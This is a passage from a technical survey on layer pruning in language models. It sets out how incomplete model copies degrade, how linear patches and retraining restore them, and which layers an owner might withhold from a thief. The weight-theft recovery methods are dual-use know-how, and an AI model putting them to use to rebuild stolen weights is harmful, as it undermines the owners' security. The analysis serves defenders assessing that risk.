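The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and, in brackets, the average score on nine tests, most of them multiple-choice. Ding, Tong and colleagues do not report perplexity for the intact model.

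| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SLEB | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (intact) | not given (61.9%) | not given (61.9%) | not given (61.9%) |
| 3 | 16.7 (57.1%) | 14.2 (56.4%) | 14.7 (57.8%) |
| 6 | 36.4 (50.5%) | 19.5 (51.4%) | 18.9 (52.3%) |
| 9 | 82.0 (45.1%) | 27.5 (45.4%) | 24.6 (46.9%) |
| 12 | 158.0 (39.1%) | 58.1 (38.1%) | 38.1 (39.5%) |

Other papers usually report a perplexity of 5.47 for the intact model, but that figure cannot serve as the baseline here. Basu and colleagues measured 5.47 for the intact model and only 7.9 to 8.5 after removing four well-chosen layers, so the two groups must have tested differently. The growth within each column is still informative. Under ShortGPT, perplexity rose about fivefold between three and nine missing layers, and Men and colleagues' own figures show a similar rise.

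At 12 layers, the highest perplexity in the table is four times the lowest, while the test averages differ by less than two points. Guessing would score roughly 28% on these nine tests, so even the Shapley method kept only about a third of the intact model's margin above guessing. The score on LAMBADA, the one of the nine that requires the model to supply the last word of a passage without a list of options, fell from 74% to 17%.

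The Shapley method's lead over SLEB is less certain than it appears in the table. When Ding, Tong and colleagues changed the calibration text or the number of samples, the method's perplexity stayed between 24.6 and 25.8 with nine layers removed. With 12 removed, it ranged from 38 to 62, which includes SLEB's 58.

The difference from ShortGPT is much larger, probably because of where the removed layers were. ShortGPT removed nine consecutive layers, 21 to 29, while SLEB and the Shapley method spread their removals across the middle and upper parts of the model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. With eight layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its GSM8K score if the skipped layers were spread out and 40% if they were allowed to be adjacent. Removing several small groups of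 layers can therefore do less harm than removing one large block, contrary to what Gromov and colleagues expected, but thieves will more often be missing a large block.

### When one measure is not enough

The selection methods of 2024 looked dependable partly because researchers tested them so often on Llama 2. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, show that choosing by cosine alone can fail badly on other models. They point out that the cosine ignores how much a layer changes the length of the stream, and they combine two measurements:

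S_l = 1 − average cosine between h_(l-1) and h_l

D_l = average of ‖h_l − h_(l-1)‖²

Importance_l = α × sigmoid(D_l) + (1 − α) × S_l / 2

S_l is again block influence, and the sigmoid function maps D_l to a value between 0 and 1. They set the weight α by pruning the model with different values of α, measuring perplexity on 100 samples and narrowing the range step by step. Squaring heavily emphasizes a few very large changes, so a second version of D_l averages the absolute change in each coordinate instead.

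Chen and colleagues report that, with a quarter of Llama-2-7B removed, the squared version retained 91.4% of the original model's average score over ten tests, compared with 88.5% for ShortGPT. This lead comes from one test, WSC, which asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. The squared version scored 60.6% on WSC, while the intact model scored only 37.5%, well below chance. Without WSC, ShortGPT has the higher average, 44.0% compared with 43.0%.

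The evidence from newer models is stronger. Removing eight of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average score on eight multiple-choice tests from 62.8% to 49.0% with SimDiff and to 36.8% with ShortGPT, only a few points above guessing. Removing 12 layers from Mistral-7B resulted in a perplexity of 1,833 with ShortGPT and 1,131 with the squared version of SimDiff, but only 48 with the version that uses absolute changes. Both SimDiff versions were tested on Wikipedia text, which was also used to choose the layers. This may have improved their results a little, but it cannot explain a gap of this size.

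Basu and colleagues use a different test, which tracks how a small disturbance travels through the model. For each layer they compute

ρ_l = (relative squared error after layer l) / (relative squared error before it)

and remove the layers whose ratio is closest to 1, because those neither amplify nor dampen the disturbance. In Llama-2-7B this picked mostly middle layers, and with eight removed, perplexity was 14.6, compared with 23.8 for block influence. Yet with four removed, block influence kept the better average on four multiple-choice tests, 68.2% to 65.1%. On Mistral-7B, block influence won on both counts. An engineer therefore has to try several criteria on each new model.

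Newer models seem to tolerate layer removal less well than older ones of similar size. In Ding, Tong and colleagues' tests, removing nine layers chosen by block influence gave a perplexity of about 2,550 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 82 for Llama-2-7B. Choosing the layers by the Shapley method narrowed the gap, but the newer model still did worse, at 45 compared with 25. One possible cause is longer training. *LayerSkip* (2024) reports that Llama 3 models stopped at an early layer have 100 to 1,000 times the perplexity of Llama 2 models stopped in the same way, and its experiments link this to the larger number of training tokens. If that is right, the well-known Llama 2 results overstate what a thief could do with part of a current model of similar size.

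Llama 2 13B, which has more redundant layers, had a perplexity of 10.4 after SimDiff removed 12 of its 40 layers and 34.7 after ShortGPT removed the same number.

### Is careful selection worth the trouble?

Many of these differences shrink if the engineer retrains the model afterwards. *SkipGPT* (2025) compares versions of Llama-2-7B that had a quarter of the model removed and were then retrained with LoRA. Three quite different ways of choosing what to remove gave similar averages on seven multiple-choice tests: 62.7% for both ShortGPT and LaCo, and 62.2% for a method that estimates importance from gradients. The intact model scored 70.0% after the same retraining.

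Selection can still go wrong. In the same comparison, a method that ranked layers by their effect on perplexity had the lowest perplexity of the four on Wikipedia text, 7.7, but the worst test average, 57.9%. Results before retraining also don't reliably predict results after it. When Chen and colleagues removed 12 layers from Llama-3.1-8B, the version with absolute changes scored higher at first, 41.2% to 38.8%, but after 142 minutes of LoRA training the squared version scored higher, 50.1% to 49.8%.

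The choice of layers matters a great deal if the remover cannot retrain the model. Retraining makes it matter much less, at least among the middle and later layers that these methods pick. An owner who withholds a block from that range should therefore not rely on its position to defeat a thief who has a GPU and some text for retraining.

### Skipping different layers for different inputs

All these methods remove the same layers for every input. Run-time skipping keeps the whole model in memory and uses only part of it at a time. LayerSkip trains a model to stop early by randomly leaving out layers during training and adding a loss that rewards good predictions from earlier layers. The resulting models were more accurate than ordinary ones when stopped early, but slightly less accurate at the last layer on some tests. An owner who trains a model this way also makes its lower layers more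 useful to anyone who steals them along with the output projection.

Other systems add a router, a small component that selects which layers to run. *FiRST* (2024) describes one that selects layers for each input sequence. When it skipped about 15% of the layers on average, it skipped different layers for translation, summarization and question answering, but similar ones for translation into German and into Chinese. SkipGPT selects separately for each token, and for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

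If different inputs need different layers, the damage from a missing layer depends on the text. *SkipOPU* (2026) gives results for SkipLayer, a run-time method, on Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 (7%) on Wikipedia text and from 20.83 to 28.03 (35%) on the Penn Treebank, another standard test text.

Averages over benchmarks can mislead in the same way. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) kept the last layer of Llama-2-7B and skipped a growing share of the layers before it. With about a third skipped, the ARC score fell from 53.1% to 32.0%, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 38.8% to 46.9%. The average over four tests fell by 13 points, which hides both the 21-point loss on ARC and the gain on TruthfulQA. That gain probably doesn't mean the damaged model knows more. Skipping only the attention parts of those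 layers lowered the average by 2 points, while skipping only the feed-forward parts lowered it by 13. An owner who kept only late attention parts secret would therefore withhold very little.

A single perplexity figure can hide serious failures. Suppose that removing a layer doesn't affect the loss on 95% of tokens but raises it by 2 on the other 5%. The average loss rises by only 0.1 and perplexity by about 11%, roughly what the table above shows for a low-impact layer. But on the affected tokens, the model gives the correct token less than a seventh of the probability it did before. If those tokens are the digits in a calculation or the names in a program, the output may be useless.

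A router that skips layers at run time can still run any layer that an input needs, but a thief is missing the same layers for every input. A low average loss under run-time skipping therefore does not mean that the thief could do without the same number of layers.

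## Removing layers one did not choose, and patching the gap

In the experiments described so far, engineers removed the layers that mattered least. Someone with an incomplete copy of a model does not choose which layers are missing. The missing layers may happen to include one the model cannot work without, and an owner who knows which layers are essential can withhold them on purpose.

A small shift in which layers are missing can greatly change how much a model degrades. *PCC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing layers 23 to 29 of Llama-3-8B, counting from 0, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.1 to 2,305. Removing a different block of seven consecutive layers, apparently 22 to 28, raised it only to 58. An engineer would choose to remove the second block, but a thief who lacks layers 23 to 29 cannot make that choice.

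### Trying every combination

Su and colleagues measured how much the position of missing layers matters. They divided each model into groups of two neighbouring layers, which gave 16 groups for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the model with every possible set of up to six groups removed. They did the same for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, but stopped at four groups for the larger Qwen3-14B. Including a layer-by-layer search of Qwen3-1.7B, they scored about 53,000 incomplete models, each with and without a linear patch. They used Wikipedia passages of only 256 tokens, which give a model little context. This helps explain why even their intact models have higher perplexities than other papers report.

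They then split the damage into parts. Write c(S) for the rise in loss when the groups in the set S are missing. For two groups i and j,

c({i, j}) = c({i}) + c({j}) + μ({i, j}),

where μ is the interaction term. Suppose that removing group 8 alone raises the loss by 0.10, removing group 9 alone raises it by 0.15, and removing both raises it by 0.45. The interaction term is then 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.20. Perplexity rises by 57%, although the two separate costs add up to a rise of only 28%. A negative term would mean that losing both groups costs less than the sum of the separate losses.

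With three groups missing, there are three individual terms, three terms for pairs and one for the trio. The general formula is

μ(S) = sum over every subset R of S of (−1)^(|S|−|R|) × c(R),

where |S| is the number of groups in S. Adding up the terms for all subsets of S gives back the total damage c(S).

### Critical layers

Su and colleagues call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Each of the four models had three to five critical groups, usually the first ones, and the first group was critical in every model. Each group has two layers, so one of them may cause most of the damage.

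The last column of the table, calculated from these counts, gives the chance that someone who lacks four randomly chosen groups lacks at least one critical group.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Critical groups | Chance of lacking a critical group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 14 | 4 | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17 | 5 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 3 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 20 | 3 | 51% |

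An engineer who chooses which layers to remove has a close to zero chance of losing a critical group, because the best sets in the search all keep every critical group. This is the main reason pruning results overstate what a thief could do with a random part of a model. If a thief lacks one contiguous block, the risk of missing a critical group depends mostly on whether the block includes the bottom of the stack, where most of these groups are.

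The interaction terms between critical groups are large and negative. If removing either of two groups ruins the model, removing both does little further damage, because the loss is already close to its ceiling. An owner who only wants to stop people from running the model with layers skipped therefore gains little by withholding a second critical group, though it might still help against someone who tries to rebuild the missing layers.

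### Why neighbours cost more together

Among the other groups, pairwise interaction terms are positive and largest for neighbours. They shrink roughly exponentially with distance, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2.9 layers in Gemma-3-4B and every 6.4 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and are close to zero for groups more than about ten layers apart.

A contiguous block therefore does a lot of extra damage. Take four missing groups in Llama-3.1-8B and suppose that the extra cost of a pair d layers apart is A × exp(−d/6.4), where A is a constant. A block of four groups has three pairs at a distance of two layers, two at four layers and one at six:

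3 × 0.73A + 2 × 0.54A + 1 × 0.39A ≈ 3.7A

If the same four groups are missing as two pairs far apart, only the interaction within each pair adds extra damage, which totals 2 × 0.73A ≈ 1.5A. Splitting the gap in two removes about 60% of the extra damage. The real reduction will differ, because even with three groups missing, pairs account for only 52 to 76% of the departure from simple addition, and larger sets of neighbours add further damage.

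The exact search confirms the pattern. With four or more groups missing, the best set to remove in every model consisted of two or three separate runs, and removing the best contiguous block instead gave a perplexity 18 to 588% higher. In Llama-3.1-8B the increase was 34% with four groups missing, 76% with five and 190% with six. With only three missing, a contiguous block was still the best choice in both Qwen models.

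This is bad news for someone missing one pipeline stage, because a stage is a contiguous block. The penalty of 18 to 588% is also for losing the least damaging block anywhere in the model, and the software that assigns stages doesn't consider how much damage losing each one would do. Losing a stage that includes a critical group would do far more damage.

It is not clear why neighbouring layers interact. A wider gap might give the next layer a more unusual input. Su and colleagues tested this by replacing each missing group with its average update, which should make the input more normal. The interaction remained, so they conclude that it comes from the lost computation itself. They also ruled out later layers restoring part of what is missing. The only explanation with some support is that nearby layers do similar work. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, groups with more similar updates had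 larger interaction terms even at the same distance, but the link was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma-3-4B. Where layers overlap, one can partly make up for the loss of its neighbour, but nothing makes up for the loss of both. That would refine the picture of a transformer as many overlapping paths, which suggests that it matters little which middle layers are missing.

### Fitting a linear patch

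A linear patch changes these results considerably. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, developed the version that Su and colleagues use. Stack its three vectors per token (the last feed-forward output before the gap, m; the stream without that output, y; and the stream after the gap, h_b) into matrices M, Y and H. The patch is the matrix T that minimises

‖Y + MT − H‖²,

the total squared error over all tokens. Setting the derivative to zero gives a direct solution:

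T = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ (H − Y)

Su and colleagues' penalty on large entries adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to MᵀM.

For example, suppose that every vector has only one number, that m is 1 for the first token and 2 for the second, and that the patch should add 3 and 5 to the stream. Then T = (1×3 + 2×5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.6. The patch adds 2.6 and 5.2, which is as close as a single multiplier can come to both targets.

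In Llama-3.1-8B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so T has 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million. If T is the identity matrix, mT equals m, and the result is the same as dropping the layers.

According to Su and colleagues' figures, removing eight layers shrinks Llama-3.1-8B from 16.1 to 12.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so those layers held about 1.75 billion weights. The patch that replaces them has about 1% as many entries. It also works on each token separately, whereas the attention parts of the missing layers brought in information from other tokens. The patch can recover that information only to the extent that the output of the layer before the gap already contains it in linear form.

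Even so, the effect can be large. Shopkhoev and colleagues removed a block of eight layers from Llama 3 8B. Perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to 2,217 without a patch, and to 21 with the least-squares patch. The average score on six multiple-choice tests changed much less, falling from 70% to 58% without the patch and to 62% with it.

When a patch replaced a quarter of the layers, larger models kept more of their scores. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 kept 88% of its test average, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept 97%. But a patch cannot make up for a very large gap. In a separate experiment with half the layers removed, the patched model averaged 38.6% on the six tests, barely above the 37.5% or so expected from guessing.

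### With a patch, one block is easiest to lose

Su and colleagues repeated their exact search with a patch for every gap. The table gives perplexities with eight layers, or four groups, missing. The figures for the best block are calculated from percentages in their paper, so they are approximate.

| Model | Intact | Best eight layers to drop | Best contiguous block to drop | The best eight to drop, after patching | Best eight layers to patch |
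|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 73.4 | about 94 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 46.7 | about 164 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 33.6 | about 45 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0 | 23.1 | about 27 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the best removal without a patch raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. The best removal with a patch used a different set of layers and raised it to 22.2. Spreading the gaps out worked best without a patch. With a patch, the best set was a single block in both Qwen models and a block plus one separate run in the other two models. Across all 18 combinations of model and gap size, the best single block was the best patched set in nine cases and within 5% of the best in thirteen.

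This is because the patch reproduces the joint effect of all the layers in a block, including their interaction. With six groups missing from Llama-3.1-8B, interaction accounted for 57% of the loss increase without patches and 28% with them.

Patches for several separate gaps do not combine well, because each one fits a model in which everything else is intact. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B, removing the best eight layers to drop and patching the gaps gave worse perplexity than leaving the gaps empty. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Removing seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a method that can leave several separate gaps, gave a perplexity of 14.5, and adding least-squares patches raised it to 70.

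For someone who lacks a single pipeline stage, the outcome therefore depends on whether they can fit a patch. If they can, it helps that the missing layers are contiguous, because the same number of layers missing from two different parts of the model would be harder to patch.

The position of the block still matters. In a finer, layer-by-layer test on Llama-3.1-8B, Su and colleagues patched two different blocks of eight layers. Perplexity was 40.4 when they chose the block that changed the stream's direction least, which is ReplaceMe's criterion. It was 24.3 when they chose the block by estimating how much the patch's remaining errors would affect the loss. Patching most missing stages will give worse results than patching the second block, so 22.2 is close to a best case for a thief.

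### Perplexity can favour the wrong layers

The layers whose removal least harms perplexity can be the worst ones to lose for other purposes. Su and colleagues also ran a greedy search that fits a patch before scoring each candidate. Removing the eight layers it chose from Llama-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 22.6, but the model's MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, barely above guessing. Removing the block that gave a perplexity of 40.4 left the MMLU score at 66.3%.

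The first model still followed the answer format, giving at least 80% of its probability to the four answer letters, but it could rarely identify the correct one. Su and colleagues trace the difference to middle layers that MMLU depends on but that hardly affect the prediction of Wikipedia text. When the search instead minimised errors on MMLU questions, it removed late layers and the score stayed at 67.6%.

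Large models also lose capability when layers are removed. Removing 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers and patching the gap raised its perplexity only from 10.1 to 13.3, but lowered its MMLU score from 83.5% to 52.4%.

An owner who withholds a late block may leave the thief with much of the model's exam knowledge, while withholding the right middle layers can remove it, even if the thief patches the gap and the perplexity looks good. However, the evidence is limited to English text and multiple-choice tests, and the right layers to withhold differ between models. Qwen3-14B scored 80.8% on MMLU when intact, 68.4% without the ten layers with the lowest block influence, and 23.4% without the ten-layer block that ReplaceMe's rule picked.

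### Simpler and stronger patches

Other patches differ mainly in how much they try to restore. The simplest corrects only the length of the residual stream. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prune&Comp*, found that every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B makes the stream larger, by more than 70% in the most extreme early layer. After a removal, the stream that reaches the next layer is therefore too small. Their method multiplies it by

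α = average over coordinates of (mean absolute value after the layer / mean absolute value before it),

one number for each removed layer. The next layer's update does not change, because Norm cancels any overall scaling of its input. What changes is the balance in the sum. Without the correction, later updates are too large compared with what the earlier layers contributed. The method can build α into the existing weights by scaling the embedding and the output matrices of every layer below the gap.

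With seven layers of Llama-2-7B removed, the method lowered perplexity from 18.5 to 11.5. Part of that improvement probably comes from reselecting which layers to remove after each correction, which a thief cannot do.

LinearPatch, the method of Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, scales each coordinate of the stream separately. A few special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, have values above 1,000 in some coordinates, and a scale that suits them suits few other tokens. The method therefore rotates the stream with a fixed matrix H that spreads these extremes over all coordinates, applies the scales, and rotates back. The whole operation is one matrix,

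P = H D Hᵀ,

where D has the scales on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With nine layers of Llama-2-7B missing, perplexity was 35.7 without a patch, 20.7 with scaling alone and 18.6 with the rotation added.

Wang and colleagues correct even fewer coordinates. Their method, PCC, finds the 0.5% of coordinates that change most across the gap, about 20 out of 4,096, and fits a scale and a constant for each. On a gap of seven consecutive layers in Llama-2-7B, PCC lowered perplexity from 18.5 to 14.5, while LinearPatch lowered it to 13.3. On scattered gaps in the same model, PCC lowered perplexity only from 9.1 to 8.9.

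Ghosted Layers goes in the other direction and puts no restriction on the matrix. It finds the W that minimises

‖X_before W − X_after‖²,

where the rows of X_before and X_after are the complete residual streams on the two sides of the gap. ReplaceMe also fits a full matrix, but applies it only to the last feed-forward output. W has to remain a separate matrix in the model, which costs a little memory and time.

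Yun and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B after removing the same contiguous block of seven layers. They averaged the results over nine multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 36%.

| Patch | What it adjusts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 6.2 | 67.8% |
| None, layers dropped | – | 2,301 | 42.6% |
| Prune&Comp | Overall size of the stream | 158 | 47.3% |
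| LinearPatch | Each rotated coordinate | 57 | 53.3% |
| ReplaceMe | Last feed-forward output, full matrix | 30 | 59.7% |
| Ghosted Layers | Whole stream, full matrix | 21 | 60.0% |

The model keeps about a fifth of its margin above guessing when the block is dropped, and about three quarters with the best patch. Yun and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own method, and they had to reimplement Prune&Comp from its description. But their method's lower perplexity does not come from more data, since it used 32 sample sequences while the others used 128. The test scores of the two full matrices differ too little to matter.

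Even with the better patches, performance still depends on which layers are missing. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, removing the more damaging block gave a perplexity of 2,305, which LinearPatch reduced to 72 and PCC to 65. With the less damaging block removed instead, perplexity after patching was 25 with LinearPatch and 28 with PCC.

### Who could fit a patch

All these methods need the stream on both sides of the gap, and the stream after the gap comes only from the intact model. This is the main obstacle for a thief who has only part of the model. Yun and colleagues regard it as a minor limitation because anyone who prunes a model already has all of it.

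The stream before the gap is easier to get, because anyone who has the embedding and all the layers below the gap can compute it for any text.

Fitting the matrix T takes very little text. Shopkhoev and colleagues estimate that a reliable fit needs about as many tokens as the matrix has entries, or 16.8 million for Llama 3 8B. But 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens already determine the matrix, because each token provides one equation for every column of T and a column has 4,096 unknowns. Further tokens reduce the error. In Yun and colleagues' tests, increasing the sample from 16 to 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens lowered perplexity from 23.9 to 19.7 and barely changed the test average. Su and colleagues fitted each patch on 32,768 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors after the gap for that many tokens take up about 270 megabytes at two bytes per number.

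The customer with locked layers can observe both sides of the gap, and could therefore collect enough vectors for a patch in a day of normal use. Text from the customer's own field may even be the best choice. Shopkhoev and colleagues got 89% on a science quiz after fitting a patch on practice questions from that quiz, and 86% after fitting it on general conversations. A patch works best when the vendor locks a single block with open layers below it. The copy may still be poor, since the vendor can choose a block that no linear map reproduces well.

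Two volunteers who pool their vectors from opposite sides of the gap would need to match them token by token. If the network is still training the model, the vectors must also come from about the same time, because the missing layers keep changing. In the seven-stage run that Avraham and colleagues describe, one missing stage would be about 14% of the model if all stages were equally large, which is well within the range where patches help. But the two volunteers would also need the weights of all the other stages. No linear patch can replace the roughly 86% of the model that a volunteer with only one stage lacks.

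The interrupted thief is worst off, because a copy of the weight files includes no record of what the missing layers put out.

### A gap at the first layer

A ReplaceMe patch cannot repair a gap that begins at the first layer, because the patch has no earlier layer to attach to. Leaving the gap empty does not work either, because the first group of layers is critical.

Placing a matrix like the one in Ghosted Layers directly after the embedding would probably achieve little. An embedding depends only on the token itself, so the matrix would have to approximate the residual stream after the gap without any information about the surrounding text. A holder who lacks the first layer will most likely have to train a new one.

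### What remains possible without the vectors

A thief who cannot record the stream after the gap still has some options if they have the embedding and the output projection. The easiest is to guess the correction for size. Prune&Comp computes this correction, α, from both sides of the gap, but for a single gap α is just one number. Using only the incomplete model, a thief could try a range of values and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity on ordinary text. The results above suggest that this would help a little in a favourable case but would not repair a model with a large gap.

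A second option is to train the patch on text. Shopkhoev and colleagues patched Llama 2 7B and trained only the matrix T on public web text for 80,000 steps. Perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 22.4 to 5.4, compared with 3.4 for the intact model. Training all the remaining weights lowered it to 4.9, so training the patch alone gave most of the improvement. A thief could train the same way, starting from the identity matrix, which is equivalent to dropping the layers. But Shopkhoev and colleagues started from a patch already fitted to the intact model's vectors, so a thief would probably get worse results or need to train for longer.

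The third option requires access to the intact model's outputs. Chen, Bai and colleagues ran the intact Llama-2-7B on 5,000 text sequences and saved the 100 most probable next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then adjusted the matrix P until the shortened model gave those tokens similar probabilities, which took about 30 minutes on one GPU. With nine layers missing, perplexity fell from 18.6 to 8.6 on Wikipedia text, which was also the source of the training sequences, and from 19.3 to 13.0 on general web text. The intact model's perplexity was 5.5 on the Wikipedia text and 7.0 on the web text.

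They also trained the patch to match the stream after the gap instead of the final probabilities, but this worked less well, with a perplexity of 15.3 on Wikipedia text. A thief who can query the model may therefore need the hidden vectors only as a starting point, or perhaps not at all. However, the 5,000 sequences come to about ten million tokens, with 100 probabilities for each, and a public interface that returns only text, or only a few probabilities per token, would not supply this data.

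## Which abilities are lost and how far retraining restores them

Most of the patching results rest on perplexity and multiple-choice scores, and a model can do well on both while being unable to solve a school math problem. *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models* (Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) removed six consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the block that changed the residual stream's direction least. The model's MMLU score fell only from 68.2% to 67.4%, but its score on the math word problems in GSM8K fell from 75.6% to 1.3%. With ten layers removed, it still scored 64.1% on MMLU but solved none of the GSM8K problems.

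### The same questions, ranked or answered

MMLU and GSM8K differ in both subject and form. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of form by running the same MMLU questions in different ways while skipping layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B one at a time. Only the first few layers mattered much when the software compared the probabilities of the supplied answers. Skipping middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially when the model had to write until it reached an answer.

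Other tests on Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. Skipping an early layer lowered scores by up to 30 points on HellaSwag and up to 80 on a task that requires finding the value stored under a given key. Skipping a middle or late layer hardly affected either score. The most damaging single-layer removal lowered the score by about 6 points on MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, and by about 60 on GSM8K. The comparison is not quite fair, because guessing limits how far a multiple-choice score can fall, but the gap is very large.

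A thief whose copy lacks some late layers may therefore still be able to use it to sort documents or look things up in a text. The same copy could be nearly useless for programming or calculation until the thief repairs it.

### One missing layer

To find which layers written answers depend on, Shrestha and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each altered model on math (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval+) and summarization (XSUM). Skipping some layers made little difference, including several early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Skipping others sharply lowered the math or programming score, and these layers differed between models and between tasks. The summaries stayed about as good unless skipping a layer damaged the model's writing in general.

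In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found large drops in GSM8K scores at layers 6, 23 and 35 (counting from 0), with losses of more than 50 points in the worst cases. They then disabled the 32 attention heads in layer 35, the last layer, one at a time. These heads work in parallel. Disabling most of them made little difference, but disabling certain ones lowered the score by about 60 points.

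These results seem to conflict with the small rises in perplexity from skipping most single layers of Llama-2-7B, but perplexity averages over all tokens and can hide damage to the few that matter. Neither study retrained its models after removing a single layer, and a gap that small may be easy to repair, so the results don't show that withholding one well-chosen layer is enough to protect a model.

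### Wrong sums and unmatched brackets

A damaged model may score low because it repeats itself. Shrestha and colleagues measured repetition and found that it explains only some of the failures. Skipping layer 2 of Qwen produced both repetitive text and low scores, but the text stayed largely fluent near the sharpest score drops in Qwen and Llama. Skipping layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble after giving valid answers, but its scores did not drop.

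The fluent answers contained arithmetic errors. In one problem, a man has 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day, and the model must calculate how many eggs he collects in a week. An altered model set up the calculation correctly but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then gave 364 × 7 as 2,448, which is also wrong.

To test arithmetic without written working, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. For each altered model, they recorded how much the log-probability of the correct digit had changed and whether that digit was still the most probable next token. In Llama, skipping layers near the middle substantially lowered both measures, and the harmful layers corresponded to those where GSM8K scores fell. Skipping these layers therefore damages arithmetic itself, not only the ability to keep track of a long answer. Even the intact Llama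 gets only about 60% of the problems right, probably because it has to carry out both operations before it writes anything.

The programs these models wrote failed in a similar way. Without layer 23, Qwen mismatched brackets much more often, such as by closing a square bracket with a round one, and a program with one such error does not run. Some altered versions of Mistral instead garbled the markers that show where a block of code begins. That can break the scoring software, so part of Mistral's measured loss may come from formatting.

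### Long chains of reasoning

Small errors matter more in a long answer. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 20 steps in a row without an error about 67% of the time. At 90% per step, it does so only 12% of the time. (The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices one.)

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that reason at length before answering. Its hardest test is AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. The paper shortens Qwen3-8B in three ways: removing the layers with the lowest block influence, removing layers from the top down while keeping the last, and merging layers with LaCo. The table gives the average over the three methods.

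| Layers removed from Qwen3-8B | AIME score with up to 512 tokens of reasoning | With up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |

Giving the model that lacked two layers sixteen times as much room for reasoning raised its score by only 7 points. When layers were chosen for removal by block influence, AIME scores fell to nearly zero once about 10% of the layers were gone, while MMLU scores declined only gradually.

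Removing layers made many outputs loop, which Wang, Lyu and colleagues defined as repeating the same 30-word sequence at least ten times. The intact model looped in 10% of its outputs. This rose to 40% after removing one layer chosen by block influence and to 100% after removing two. When layers were merged instead, the rates were only 3% and 10%. Lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared can discourage repetition, but it did not help here. With one layer missing, a strong penalty of this kind cut the AIME score from 48% to 12%.

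Retraining the shortened models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the loops, but the models still performed well below the original, and the gap widened when they had more room to reason. Later results suggest that the recovery may have been limited because other models wrote the solutions.

The outcome also depended on which layers were missing. After light retraining on 1,000 solutions, Qwen3-8B solved up to 57% of the AIME problems without layers 33 and 34, but at most 20% without layers 17 and 20. These figures are imprecise because each problem is worth more than 3 percentage points and each figure is the best of five training settings, judged on the same 30 problems. The difference is still large enough to suggest that two missing middle layers can be harder to replace than two late ones.

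### Retraining on the intact model's answers

How much ability retraining restores depends heavily on the text used. Thangarasa and colleagues took 50,000 math problems with published solutions and had the intact Llama rewrite each solution. They kept the published version wherever the rewritten one reached a different final answer. They trained shortened models with LoRA on either the published solutions or the rewritten set. The table gives the GSM8K scores of these models; the intact model scored 75.6%.

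| Layers removed | No retraining | Published solutions | Solutions rewritten by the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.4% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 44.4% | 69.4% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 43.8% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 29.6% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 44.6% |

With two or four layers missing, the model did worse after training on published solutions than with no retraining. Thangarasa and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Published solutions differ in style and wording from what the model would have written, so training on them changes the weights to imitate those differences as well as to compensate for the missing layers. Training on the intact model's own text requires less unrelated change. The benefit of using that text was smaller for Mistral-7B, which scored 48.8% intact. With six layers missing, it scored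 20.5% after training on published solutions and 28.1% after training on solutions the intact model had written.

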